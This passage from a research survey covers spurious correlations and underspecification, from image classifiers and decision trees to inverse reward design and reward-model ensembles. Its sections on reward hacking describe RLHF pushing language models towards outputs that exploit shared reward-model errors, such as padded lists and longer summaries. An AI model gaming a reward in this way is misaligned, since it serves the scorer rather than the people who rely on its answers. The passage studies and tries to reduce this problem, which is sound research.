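The same pattern appeared when Benoit and colleagues trained a small image network on pictures that pair a digit with a vehicle. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points away from each method's best mix rate, and neither a different penalty weight nor more hypotheses made up the loss. They also tested the methods on CelebA photographs, with hair colour as the label and gender as a completely correlated spurious feature:

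| Mix rate | D-BAT | Sequential DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 50% | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 0% | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Each method did best at the predicted mix rate, but only by one or two points, and sequential DivDis matched D-BAT even at 100%. Having any cross-type photographs mattered much more than having the ideal proportion. But the table has no results for mix rates between 0 and 50%, where a system that has only begun to receive a new kind of input would probably be.

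Benoit and colleagues suggest combining the two penalties according to an estimate of the mix rate, or collecting unlabelled data with a suitable mix rate. Either would be hard for a designer who hasn't identified the spurious feature.

### The network's preferences

The choice of network also matters. Benoit and colleagues used both methods to train ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches. They pretrained the networks on ImageNet in several ways, some without labels, then trained them on a completely correlated version of Waterbirds and on Office-Home. The table gives worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and average accuracy for Office-Home. The D-BAT figures are for its second model, and the DivDis figures are for its best head.

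| Network and pretraining | Waterbirds: ordinary | Waterbirds: D-BAT | Waterbirds: DivDis | Office-Home: ordinary | Office-Home: D-BAT | Office-Home: DivDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% | 10.4% | 9.5% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-50, with labels | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% | 58.3% | 58.2% | 55.9% |
| ResNet-50, without labels (MoCo-v2) | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% | 25.2% | 27.1% | 28.3% |
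| ViT, with labels | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% | 75.9% | 79.2% | 70.7% |
| ViT, without labels (MAE) | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% | 61.2% | 61.9% | 47.9% |

Pretraining ResNet-50 with labels raised DivDis from 25.0% to 70.5% on Waterbirds. Replacing that network with a ViT pretrained on the same labels lowered the result to 22.7%, although the ViT was much better on Office-Home. The network with the highest ImageNet accuracy after fine-tuning, MAE, was not the best choice for either method on either dataset.

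On Office-Home, the choice of network mattered more than diversification. Switching from the labelled ResNet-50 to the labelled ViT added 17.6 points to ordinary training, while D-BAT's second model was at most 3.3 points better than ordinary training with either network.

#### Orderly rules that nobody meant

Benoit and colleagues tested whether diversification produces arbitrary labellings, as the counting argument might suggest, by measuring how easily a network can learn the rules that the methods find. They used a rule to label some images, trained two new networks on them from different random starts, and measured how often the networks agreed on other images. If a rule is easy to learn, both networks should give similar answers.

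On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, the new networks agreed on 83% of images after learning the intended rule and on 63% when the shifted images had random labels. They agreed on 82% for rules found by D-BAT and 81% for rules found by DivDis. The methods had therefore found orderly rules that networks learn easily. But these rules matched the intended labels on only 60.1% and 57.3% of images, respectively, while guessing would match 50%.

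#### Reversing which network does better

In another CIFAR-10 experiment, Benoit and colleagues showed that the best choice of network can depend on the unlabelled data. They compared ResNet18, a convolutional network, with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a simpler network without convolutions. For each network, they chose a spurious rule that it learns more readily than the intended rule. On every training image, the intended rule and both spurious rules gave the same label.

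They then made two unlabelled sets. In the first, the MLP's preferred rule was always wrong and ResNet18's was right half the time. The second set reversed this. D-BAT gave these results:

| Unlabelled images | MLP | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| The MLP's preferred rule is always wrong | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| ResNet18's preferred rule is always wrong | 55.4% | 77.0% |

D-BAT's first model learns whichever rule is easiest for its network to learn, so the second model learns the intended rule only if the first rule is wrong on nearly all the unlabelled images. The network that works best with one of the two sets of unlabelled images is not the best for the other.

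### More hypotheses did not help

When a network's first two hypotheses miss the intended rule, training more may not help. Benoit and colleagues tested whether extra hypotheses could close the gap between the second-best network and the best one for each method and dataset. On Waterbirds, the second-best network's best DivDis head scored 49.4% with two heads, 51.7% with three and 48.4% with five, while the best network reached 70.5% with two heads. With D-BAT, the second model scored 57.1% and the next three scored about 45% each.

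Training as many as 64 DivDis heads reduced accuracy further. Benoit and colleagues tentatively suggest that training no longer minimises the penalty well because DivDis averages it over all pairs of heads. Sixty-four heads form 2,016 pairs, so separating two near-duplicates hardly changes the average. They suggest that penalising the most similar pair might work better.

On the collages from Teney's team, four heads did better than two, but each extra head had another predictive tile to learn. Waterbirds has two deliberately correlated features, and a third head may separate images by a property unrelated to either.

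### Does ordinary training already learn the features?

The effect of pretraining suggests another explanation for DivDis's success. A network may already represent both the bird and the background, but its last layer may give too much weight to the background. To test this, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network in the usual way, discarded its last layer and trained a new one on a small set with equal numbers of every combination of label and spurious feature. On the original Waterbirds data, retraining the last layer on about 500 images raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%.

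The original data include some birds on the wrong background, which might have taught the network to recognise birds, so Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the training without those images. The network's worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but rose to 94% when they put the same birds on a plain grey background. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5%, so the first network had learned to recognise birds almost as well, even though the background predicted every training label.

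Retraining the last layer also helped on other datasets with complete correlation. The networks in this table learned their features from data with no cross-type examples, and only the new last layer was trained on such examples.

| Dataset | Spurious feature | Worst group before | Worst group after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 31.9% | 89.9% |
| CivilComments (toxic online comments) | Mention of a group such as women or Muslims | 8.4% | 66.5% |
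| Coloured digits | Colour | 0.0% | 77.3% |

#### The exception: digits and vehicles

The explanation fails for images that pair a digit with a vehicle when the digit predicts every label. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a control network on the digits alone, then retrained its last layer to recognise the vehicles, and it reached 61.4% worst-group accuracy. A network trained on the full images did about as well after the same retraining, so seeing the vehicles during the initial training had added little or nothing.

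The control also weakens a result that seemed favourable. When clothing replaced vehicles, retraining gave high accuracy under complete correlation, but the digits-only control also reached 92.1%. A feature extractor trained on digits is evidently good enough to tell coats from dresses. When the harder feature was a second digit, using the full images helped, giving 99% accuracy against 92% for the control.

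Complete correlation is an unusually severe test. When the digit matched the vehicle in 99% of training images, retraining the last layer recovered the vehicle almost as well as possible. One cross-type image in a hundred was therefore enough for the network to learn useful features, though its original last layer did not fully use them.

DivDis and D-BAT both reached over 70% average accuracy on vehicles in their developers' experiments with complete correlation. These results aren't directly comparable with 61.4% because the networks and accuracy measures differ, but they suggest that diversification can make a network learn a feature that ordinary training would ignore.

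#### Where the features come from

On Waterbirds, pretraining supplies most of the useful features. Without it, retraining the last layer on the original data gave a worst-group accuracy of 53.9%. A network pretrained on ImageNet reached 88.7% when only a new last layer was trained on Waterbirds. On CelebA, which has far more training images, retraining the last layer gave 85.0% even without pretraining.

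Retraining the last layer doesn't remove every preference, however. ImageNet networks tend to classify images by texture when texture and shape conflict. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of one such network on images with altered textures, and the share of conflicting images it classified by shape rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training a whole network on those images raised the share to 81.4%.

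To balance the retraining set, last-layer retraining also requires someone to know the spurious feature and identify it in each image. DivDis doesn't require this, and in Lee's experiments it also needed far fewer labels. On Waterbirds, both explanations can be partly right, with pretraining supplying the features and diversification turning them into alternative classifiers before anyone has identified the background as a problem.

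### Listing every near-optimal decision tree

For some small model classes, a computer can find every near-optimal model without depending on which solutions a network tends to learn. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022) did this for decision trees in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*. A decision tree sorts each case through a series of yes-or-no questions until it reaches a "leaf", which assigns a label. Ten yes-or-no features are enough to form more than 9 × 10²⁰ trees up to four questions deep.

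Xin and colleagues score a tree by its training error plus a penalty λ for each leaf, which favours small trees. Their program, TreeFARMS, finds the lowest possible score and then lists every tree within a chosen percentage of it. It rules out whole groups of trees at once, so it doesn't have to check each one.

Suppose the best score is 0.20 and the tolerance is 10%, so a tree must score 0.22 or less. Suppose also that λ is 0.01 and a partly built tree has five leaves, of which the finished ones misclassify 18% of the data. Its score will be at least 0.23 even if the rest of the tree makes no mistakes, so the program can discard every tree that extends it. The program also saves memory by storing shared subtrees only once.

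On Monk2, a small benchmark, TreeFARMS found about 100 million near-optimal trees in 46 seconds. In the same time, a standard method for sampling trees found 488 distinct ones, and other methods found about 20,000. Most of the trees from these other methods were not near-optimal. On COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records used to predict reoffending, a tolerance of 15% and a smaller leaf penalty gave about 10¹² trees.

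Judging by these numbers, repeated training may find only a small part of a near-optimal set. A theorem by Xin and colleagues implies that if the best score is 0.20, the set with a 10% tolerance contains the best tree for any dataset made by removing 1% of the examples. A designer with a complete list of the set could therefore remove a suspicious group of that size and find the new best tree without training again.

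The list may still be too long for a person to read, but a few questions could shorten it greatly. If every answer eliminated half of the trees, 27 answers would reduce 100 million trees to one, and 40 would reduce 10¹² to one. Real answers would shorten the list more slowly, because near-optimal trees make mistakes and one wrong label shouldn't eliminate a tree. A user can also filter the list directly, for example by keeping only trees that don't use age.

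This works because each feature in the table has a meaning people can recognise, and because small trees can express useful rules about such data. Images have no comparable list of features. Even with tabular data, if no column records whether a cow is alive, no tree can use that fact.

### When finding the intended rule takes too long

Data from several sources can also help separate an intended feature from a spurious one. If grass predicts cows well in one collection of photographs but poorly in another, while the animal's shape predicts them equally well in both, that difference is a reason to favor shape. Arjovsky's group introduced a method based on this idea. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*, studied when such methods can succeed.

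The number γ measures how diverse the sources are. It is larger when the spurious features vary more from source to source among cases that share the same intended features. If γ is zero, even unlimited data may not identify the intended features.

When γ is above zero, Zhou and colleagues find that the number of examples needed from each source is proportional to

k(d − k)/(Eγ²),

where d is the number of dimensions in the data, k is the number that carry the intended information, and E is the number of sources. Doubling γ reduces the requirement to a quarter. Doubling the number of equally diverse sources halves the requirement per source, so the total stays the same. The formula assumes linear relationships and normally distributed data, and the sources must differ in every spurious direction.

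Even with enough data, the problem may take too long to solve. Zhou and colleagues construct cases, with as few as two sources, in which trying every candidate finds the intended direction from a reasonable number of examples but takes exponential time. They show that any fast algorithm for these cases would also solve another problem that they assume has no fast solution.

The result is a worst case and depends on that unproved assumption, so it doesn't imply that photographs of cows are this hard. But it distinguishes two kinds of failure that look alike from outside. A system may miss the intended rule because its data leave several possibilities open, or because finding the one remaining possibility takes too long. A person's answer would add missing information only in the first case, though it might still reduce computation in the second.

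### Diversity in larger networks

Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, tested whether penalizing similarity between networks produces better ensembles than varying only their random seeds. For images, one penalty compared how each pair of networks represents the similarities between examples. If one network treats two photographs as alike because both show grass, the penalty encourages the other to group them differently. Yunis then trained a linear classifier on the networks' combined features and found a substantial improvement over random ensembles on shifted data.

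The same approach did not help language models. Yunis tried many versions of the similarity penalty, methods that make the models' predictions differ, and methods that give extra weight to particular tokens (the words and word fragments a language model predicts). None clearly beat random ensembles at predicting text from outside the training distribution.

The image test measures whether a new classifier can extract more useful information from the ensemble, while the language test scores the ensemble's own predictions. Averaging those predictions could hide a useful alternative in a language model, and average prediction loss doesn't show whether any one model has learned the intended meaning of an ambiguous task. The result is still a reason not to assume that successes with images of birds and backgrounds will carry over to language.

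### Averaging the hypotheses without asking

Shamsi and colleagues use several hypotheses in test-time adaptation, in which a trained model keeps adjusting some of its weights to new, unlabelled images. The usual objective is to reduce the entropy of the predictions, which makes them more confident. An engineer could not have used entropy to pick the best of the five runs described earlier, whose accuracies ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy had an accuracy of 34.6%, and the most accurate run had the second-highest entropy.

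The method adapts several copies of the model's normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network, and shares all the other weights. Penalties keep the copies apart, for instance by making their predictions differ or, as Teney's team did, by making the copies respond to different changes in the input. The system then combines the copies' predictions. Accuracy improved by 3 to 4% on mixed kinds of image corruption and by 2 to 3% when the images arrived one at a time. Much of the second gain may come simply from using several copies, because a simple ensemble of ViTs already improved accuracy by 2.23%.

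Nobody has to answer a question, which is convenient when images arrive continuously. Choosing a run by asking for labels could also require many of them. The two most accurate of the five runs differ by 3.3 points, and the bound from Lee's group gives labels for about 9,700 randomly chosen images to choose among all five with 95% confidence. The runs differ in how well they classify blurred photographs, so there may be no simple question about what was meant that would separate them.

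## 2017 to 2026: ambiguous rewards and preferences

A classifier that has learned the background instead of the animal makes mistakes only when someone gives it an unusual photograph, such as a cow on sand. If the ambiguous rule is a goal, a system that pursues it will seek out cases where the rule is wrong. Suppose a program scores answers to questions, and one answer in a hundred is long and empty but scores higher than any good answer. An answer picked at random is empty 1% of the time. The highest-scoring of 64 answers is empty 47% of the time, because that is the chance that at least one of the 64 is empty.

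According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), strong optimisation during training pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in the scorer's own training data. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes an imperfect reward as αq + (1 − α)s, where q is the output's true acceptability and s is a spurious component. With α = 0.7, an output with q = 0.8 and s = 0 scores 0.56, while a worse one with q = 0.5 and s = 1 scores 0.65. If outputs of the worse kind are rare, the reward can look accurate on ordinary outputs, but an optimiser will still choose the worse kind.

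### Inverse reward design

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward a designer writes as evidence of what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. In the paper's example, Alice writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target, with maps of dirt and grass in mind. Her reward works well on those maps, but many others would too, so the robot should keep as candidates all the rewards that would have led to similar behaviour there.

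A reward here is a weighted sum wᵀφ, where φ counts the features of a path, such as squares of grass, and w gives the points for each. The method assumes that Alice is more likely to write a reward if it produces behaviour she likes on the training maps:

P(w̃ | w\*) ∝ exp(β · w\*ᵀφ̃).

Here w̃ is the reward she writes, w\* is the one she intends, and φ̃ is the average feature count of the robot's paths on the training maps when it follows w̃. A larger β means that Alice is better at designing rewards. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a candidate w is the intended reward is

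P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · wᵀφ̃) / Z(w),

where P(w) is the prior probability and Z(w) adds up the exponential over all the rewards Alice could have written.

Suppose the robot then encounters lava. The training maps contained none, so the lava count in φ̃ is zero whatever reward Alice wrote. The weight on lava therefore has no effect on the exponential or on Z(w), and her reward gives the robot no information about that weight.

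To put numbers on this, let the target be worth 10 points and each square of dirt cost 1. The direct route crosses three squares of dirt and one of lava, and a detour crosses seven squares of dirt. Alice's reward gives lava zero points, but the robot considers three weights equally likely:

| Points for lava | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −13 | 3 |
| 0 | 7 | 3 |
| +20 | 27 | 3 |

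A robot that takes Alice's reward literally drives through the lava. A robot that averages the three candidate rewards does the same, because the direct route has an average score of 7. Hadfield-Menell's team therefore has the robot choose the route with the best worst-case score, which is the detour. This planner would also leave the vase alone in the earlier example, unlike the prudent CoinRun agent, which averaged its two reward functions.

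#### What the robot avoided

The team tested the method in simulated grids. The training maps had only dirt, grass and a target, while 5% of each test map was lava. Robots that used inverse reward design entered the lava much less often than robots that followed the written reward literally.

In another test, two sensors identified the terrain, and they always agreed in training. On the test maps, one sensor classified lava as the target and the other classified it as grass. The cautious robot went to the real target, which both sensors identified correctly.

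In a harder version, the robot had no category for lava and received 50 numbers describing each square. It still avoided lava when Alice's reward used those numbers directly. All the methods did worse when a classifier first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that this caution also makes the robot miss opportunities, since it would avoid an unexpected pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava. The candidate rewards also have to include a reasonable approximation of the intended one, just as KWIK's list had to include the true rule. The researchers expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be essential.

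### Asking the designer to choose between rewards

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) added those questions. Suppose Alice writes a reward for a program that buys plane tickets. She penalises price and layovers, and the program picks the flight she wants from the training set. She forgets to penalise overnight flights because the program never wrongly picked one. Her reward shows which training flight is best, but not how she would rank the others.

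The active version asks Alice to choose between two rewards, one that would lead the program to buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would lead it to buy an $8 daytime flight. Neither flight is her favourite, but she would pay $3 to avoid flying overnight, so she picks the second reward. The program learns from her choice that avoiding the overnight flight matters more to her than saving $2.

#### How the program picks a question

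For each possible question, the program calculates the expected information gain:

H(answer) − average of H(answer | reward).

H is entropy, which measures how hard the answer is to predict. The first term favours questions that split the remaining candidates evenly, as query by committee does. The second penalises questions that Alice can't answer consistently. If she would answer at random regardless of her true reward, the two terms are equal and the gain is zero.

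Checking every possible set of rewards would take too long, so the program builds each question one reward at a time, adding whichever reward raises the expected gain most. This worked as well as searching 10,000 random questions. The researchers also tried questions in which the designer adjusts the weight of one feature while the others stay fixed, which people may find easier.

#### How many questions it took

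With 10,000 candidate rewards, five answers to small questions, even randomly chosen ones, were enough to produce better behaviour in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design. Ordinary inverse reward design still did worse after 20 repetitions, because its only question is which reward is best.

The other experiments used a million candidates and 20 questions. A designer who chooses among five options per question needs at least nine answers to identify one candidate in a million, since eight answers can distinguish only 5⁸, or 390,625. Actively chosen questions did much better than random ones, especially later on, when random questions rarely reduced the remaining uncertainty. The method often recovered the true reward completely.

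A simulated designer gave all the answers, so these results don't show how accurately people would choose. The program also became nearly certain of a wrong answer, and behaved badly in new environments, when the true reward depended on combinations of features but its candidate rewards were all simple weighted sums.

Asking questions doesn't solve the lava problem either. Mindermann and colleagues note that the program can't infer the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment, because the rewards it compares all lead to paths without that feature. The agent still needs to be cautious about lava, or someone has to add lava to the training maps. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines active questions with cautious planning.

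### Reward models that agree until something optimises them

Language model developers usually train a *reward model* on pairs of answers for which people have marked the better one, rather than write a reward by hand. The usual formula gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B as σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the model's score and σ converts any number to a probability. Developers then use the scores to pick the best of several answers, or to train a language model through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

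Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested whether reward models are underspecified. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, changing only the seed. They then fine-tuned each copy five times for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering questions helpfully and summarising news accurately. This gave 25 reward models per size for each task.

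The models were almost equally accurate on held-out data. The largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy on the Reddit summaries (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% on helpfulness (standard deviation 0.6 points). But when two models from different pretraining runs were used to select the best of the same 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time on both tasks.

The team then had one reward model pick the best answer and the others score it. Models from other pretraining runs scored the winner much lower than the model that picked it. Models from the same run scored it higher than those from other runs did, which suggests they shared some of the picking model's errors. The gap remained at the largest model size. Training a language model with RLHF also made the reward models disagree more about its outputs, especially when training allowed it to move far from its starting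 point.

Pretraining seeds therefore mattered more than fine-tuning seeds, as D'Amour's group had found for gender associations in BERT. The choice of base model can matter even more. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) studied reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Given a prompt to name the greatest thing ever in one word, a Llama reward model scored variants of "Freedom" highest and a Gemma one scored variants of "Love" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same preferences.

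Christian's team trained its own pairs of reward models and found the same difference. Those built on Llama scored words about individual achievement higher, and those built on Gemma scored words about relationships higher. The gap narrowed with more data and had largely disappeared at roughly 100,000 preference pairs. But that much data did not close the gap between Qwen models and either of the other two families. Preference data can fit more than one set of values, and the base model then influences which set the reward model learns.

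### Ensembles and the errors they share

Combining reward models helps if they make different mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues compared two kinds of five-model ensemble, one whose members differed in their pretraining seeds and one whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. They used a single reward model and each kind of ensemble to pick the best of several candidate summaries of Reddit posts, then measured how often a larger reward model preferred the chosen summary to an ordinary one. The win rate was 85.3% for the single model, 87.3% for the fine-tuning ensemble and 90% for the pretraining ensemble.

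The larger reward model was trained on the same preference data as the ensembles, so it might share their errors. The team therefore also evaluated the outputs with PaLM 2, a language model that had not been trained on that data. PaLM 2 also preferred the ensembles' choices, but its evaluations showed more cases in which further RLHF made the outputs worse.

Even pretraining ensembles failed when all their members favoured the same feature:

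- In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After RLHF, the share rose to about half for the ensemble and for three of its members.
- Reddit summaries became twice as long and copied more from the original post. People had shown only a slight preference for longer summaries.
- News summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, which made factual errors less likely but also made the summaries less informative.

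In each case, training exaggerated a feature far beyond its level in the preference data. Eisenstein's team suggests that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but that further away their members can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

#### Why disagreement can't reveal a shared error

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) treats each reward model's score as the true quality of an answer plus an error. If every model adds two points to answers that contain a list, the scores are the same as if lists really made answers two points better, so comparing the models cannot reveal the error. Finding it requires outside information, such as an exact check of the answer.

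Adding more models has a limit too. If J models have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

If each model's error has variance σ² and any two models' errors have correlation ρ = 0.5, averaging five models reduces the error variance to 0.6σ² and averaging a hundred reduces it to 0.505σ², but no number of models can bring it below 0.5σ². When the system searches through more answers, it is more likely to pick one that scores well because of the remaining error. Under assumptions about how errors are distributed, Afrin and Shihab prove that when the system picks from K answers, the expected overestimate of the chosen answer is at most a constant times √(log K). Going from 4 answers to 64 raises this bound by 73%.

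#### How cautious to be when models disagree

An ensemble can lower its reward when its members disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several existing rules are versions of

cautious reward = −β · log(average of e^(−r/β)),

where r is each model's score. This β has a different role from the one in inverse reward design: a smaller value means more caution. If two models score an answer 4 and 0, the result approaches their average, 2, as β grows and their minimum, 0, as β shrinks. At β = 1 it is about 0.68. The cautious robot in the lava example likewise used the minimum.

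A common alternative subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. It follows from the formula if the scores have a bell-shaped distribution, but with few models it can give too low a score. For scores of 4 and 0 with β = 1, it gives −2, which is lower than either model's score.

If both models wrongly give the answer 4, the formula gives 4 whatever the value of β. Hahami and colleagues say that the method is only as informative as the ensemble's estimate of uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers the reward both where the model is uncertain and where human preferences are uncertain. An extra label might resolve the model's uncertainty, but not disagreement between people.

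### Choosing hypotheses for each user

Reward models may also disagree because people want different things. One user may prefer short answers and another detailed ones, and an average of the two might suit neither. Hypothesis reweighting (HyRe), which developed from DivDis, trains many heads on one reward model, then weights the heads using a few of a user's choices.

Lee and colleagues give head k the weight

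w_k = e^(−L_k) / Σ_j e^(−L_j),

where L_k is the number of labelled examples the head got wrong. Suppose a reward model has two heads, one that favours short answers and one that favours detail. A user compares five pairs of answers, and the short-answer head gets one pair wrong while the detail head gets three wrong. Their weights are e⁻¹/(e⁻¹ + e⁻³) = 0.88 and 0.12.

For a new pair, the short-answer head gives the longer answer a 30% chance of being preferred, and the detail head gives it 90%. With equal weights, the average is 60%, so the system would choose the longer answer. With the new weights, the average is 37%, so it chooses the shorter one. Each additional mistake multiplies a head's weight by about 0.37 before the weights are rescaled to sum to 1. One mistaken label therefore doesn't eliminate a head, whereas it would eliminate a rule in KWIK's enumeration algorithm.

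HyRe gives each head a small random network that stays fixed during training, so heads that fit the same data tend to extrapolate differently. Unlike DivDis, it doesn't penalise heads for being alike. Lee's group found in early experiments that such penalties could produce diverse but inaccurate heads. A hundred heads add only 0.03% to the size of a reward model with two billion parameters.

#### Results with a few labels

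The main test was RewardBench, a collection of 27 sets of preferences covering chat, safety, reasoning and code. HyRe received its labels separately for each set.

| Reward model | Accuracy, 2 billion parameters | Accuracy, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 88.4% | 94.0% |
| 100 heads with equal weights | 87.1% | 94.0% |
| HyRe, 1 label per set | 86.5% | 94.3% |
| HyRe, 5 labels per set | 88.5% | 94.7% |
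| HyRe, 10 labels per set | 89.7% | 95.0% |
| Best weights, found using the test answers | 93.1% | 97.2% |

At the smaller size, one label per set made the ensemble worse, and five only brought it level with the original model. Ten labels per set add up to 270 labels that the original model didn't have. The last row shows that some combinations of the heads were much better than those HyRe found.

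Reweighting also involves trade-offs. On a dataset that separates helpfulness from harmlessness, choosing weights for harmlessness raised harmlessness accuracy from 50.9% to 57.7% but lowered helpfulness accuracy from 66.3% to 64.2%. Fine-tuning for harmlessness raised harmlessness accuracy to 73.3% but lowered helpfulness accuracy to 32.1%.

HyRe did not improve results on four other datasets with shifted data, including wildlife photographs and online comments. Lee and colleagues suggest that the heads did not cover the rules these tasks required.

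#### Do well-chosen questions help?

Choosing questions actively helped much less here than it did with hand-written rewards. Lee's group chose examples using the same measure of information gain that Mindermann's group used. Accuracy on RewardBench was 84.3% after one label and 87.1% after five, compared with 85.3% and 87.0% for random examples. After 40 labels, choosing the examples with the most uncertain predictions gave 89.8%, compared with 88.8% for random ones.

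This agrees with a 2022 study of language reward models by Gleave and Irving, who found that choosing examples by ensemble disagreement worked no better than choosing them at random. They suspected that the models in their ensemble were too similar because all of them shared a pretrained base. Mindermann's program had two advantages. Its list of candidates included the true reward in the main experiments, and it could construct a question to separate any candidates that still behaved differently, whereas HyRe could only pick from existing pairs of answers.

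### Does a language model follow the value or the style?

Language models can also infer a user's preferences from examples in a prompt, without a separate reward model. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models infer a preference for a moral value or for a surface feature when both explain the examples equally well.

In one case, a user chooses between AI tools for analysing contracts. The user always picks the tool that avoids harming people and adapts to its user, over one that corrects past errors and behaves the same way for everyone. The choices could reflect the value of avoiding harm or a liking for adaptable tools. The test question then swaps the surface features:

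| | Tool the user prefers | Tool the user rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Avoids harm, adapts | Corrects errors, stays the same |
| If the value matters | Avoids harm, stays the same | Corrects errors, adapts |
| If the surface feature matters | Corrects errors, adapts | Avoids harm, stays the same |

The benchmark combines 11 values, such as justice and tradition, with 20 pairs of surface features, such as formal and informal address. Each prompt lists 5, 20 or 40 of a user's past choices, and the model must predict which of two options the user would pick.

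Nine models from Google, OpenAI and Meta followed the value in 30% of cases on average, with individual rates from 23% to 40%. Guessing would give 50%. More examples made almost no difference, as expected when every example fits both explanations. Larger models followed the value less often than smaller ones in three of five comparisons. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the average to 25%, perhaps because their reasoning often mentioned the surface features.

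As Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge, choosing the surface feature isn't necessarily a mistake, because people sometimes choose a tool for its style. But when the researchers explicitly told the models to go by the underlying value, the rate of value-based choices rose only to 33%. The models could identify which option matched a named value, so their difficulty seems to be working out the value from the examples. In a related check, people predicted the value-based choice 91% of the time, but they already knew which value the user preferred, so that figure isn't a human baseline for the main test.

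All nine models date from April 2025 or earlier. The test measures what they infer from a prompt, not what they would learn from training on such preferences. The instructions also allowed only "Option A" or "Option B" as an answer, so a model could not ask the user which explanation was right.

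## 2021 to 2026: how language models generalise from ambiguous training data

Large language models train on such varied text that pretraining might settle many of the ambiguities a small dataset leaves open. The 100 fine-tunings of BERT could not test this because they all started from the same pretrained weights. A proper test requires repeating the pretraining with new seeds, which takes so much compute that researchers have mostly done it with small models.

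### Fifty pretraining runs

Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 language models for *PolyPythias* and added five existing ones, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

Models of the same size had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests. Only two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, differed from the others by more than two standard deviations, and both had spikes in training loss.

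Models trained from different seeds had similar accuracy but often gave different answers. The team measured agreement between seeds with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement peaked at about 0.7 early in training, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. If a question has four options and the models pick each equally often, a κ of 0.5 means two models give the same answer 62.5% of the time. Some of the disagreement may come from guessing on questions too hard for such small models.

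Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used the same models to compare next-token probabilities across seeds. For the first 16 training steps, every model treats all tokens as about equally likely. The models then become more alike until step 256, as they learn how common each token is. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they start to use context and diverge sharply, although each keeps improving at predicting text. After that, they slowly reconverge.

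Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest models ended training about as far apart as they started. Predictions converged well for common words and for function words such as "the", but predictions of rare tokens ended further apart than before training.

This trend suggests that scale helps, but even the largest of these models is tiny by today's standards. The comparison also used held-out text from the training source, so it does not show how much the models would agree on shifted data.

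### A larger model that switches between rules

In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) followed single training runs of OLMo3, an open model with up to 32 billion parameters. They tested checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) on prompts whose examples fit two rules. In one prompt, the answers to three sums are 1, 2 and 3, and the next question is 68 − 60. A model that does the arithmetic will answer 8, and one that continues the sequence will answer 4.

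The 32-billion-parameter model scored 81% on this test after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its accuracy on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable, so those scores did not reveal these swings. A single training step barely changed the model's behaviour, and averaging five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. Smaller models often followed the shallow pattern throughout training. Larger ones followed the general rule more often, but still switched between the two on harder tasks.

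The choice of checkpoint affected later training too. Wen and colleagues picked one checkpoint that did well on their tests and one that did badly, and trained both on mathematics. The first then scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the second scored 29.8%. Checkpoints from one run can therefore serve as a set of hypotheses without additional training runs, provided someone has a test that separates them.

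### Spurious features in vision-language models

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of spurious features in models that process both images and text, built by working backwards from mistakes. The team started with 11,225 questions about images that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human reviewers narrowed these down to 194 errors that seemed to come from a spurious feature, such as an umbrella that makes a sunny scene look rainy. The team then generated images of each scene with and without the feature, and kept the 124 cases in which the feature lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more.

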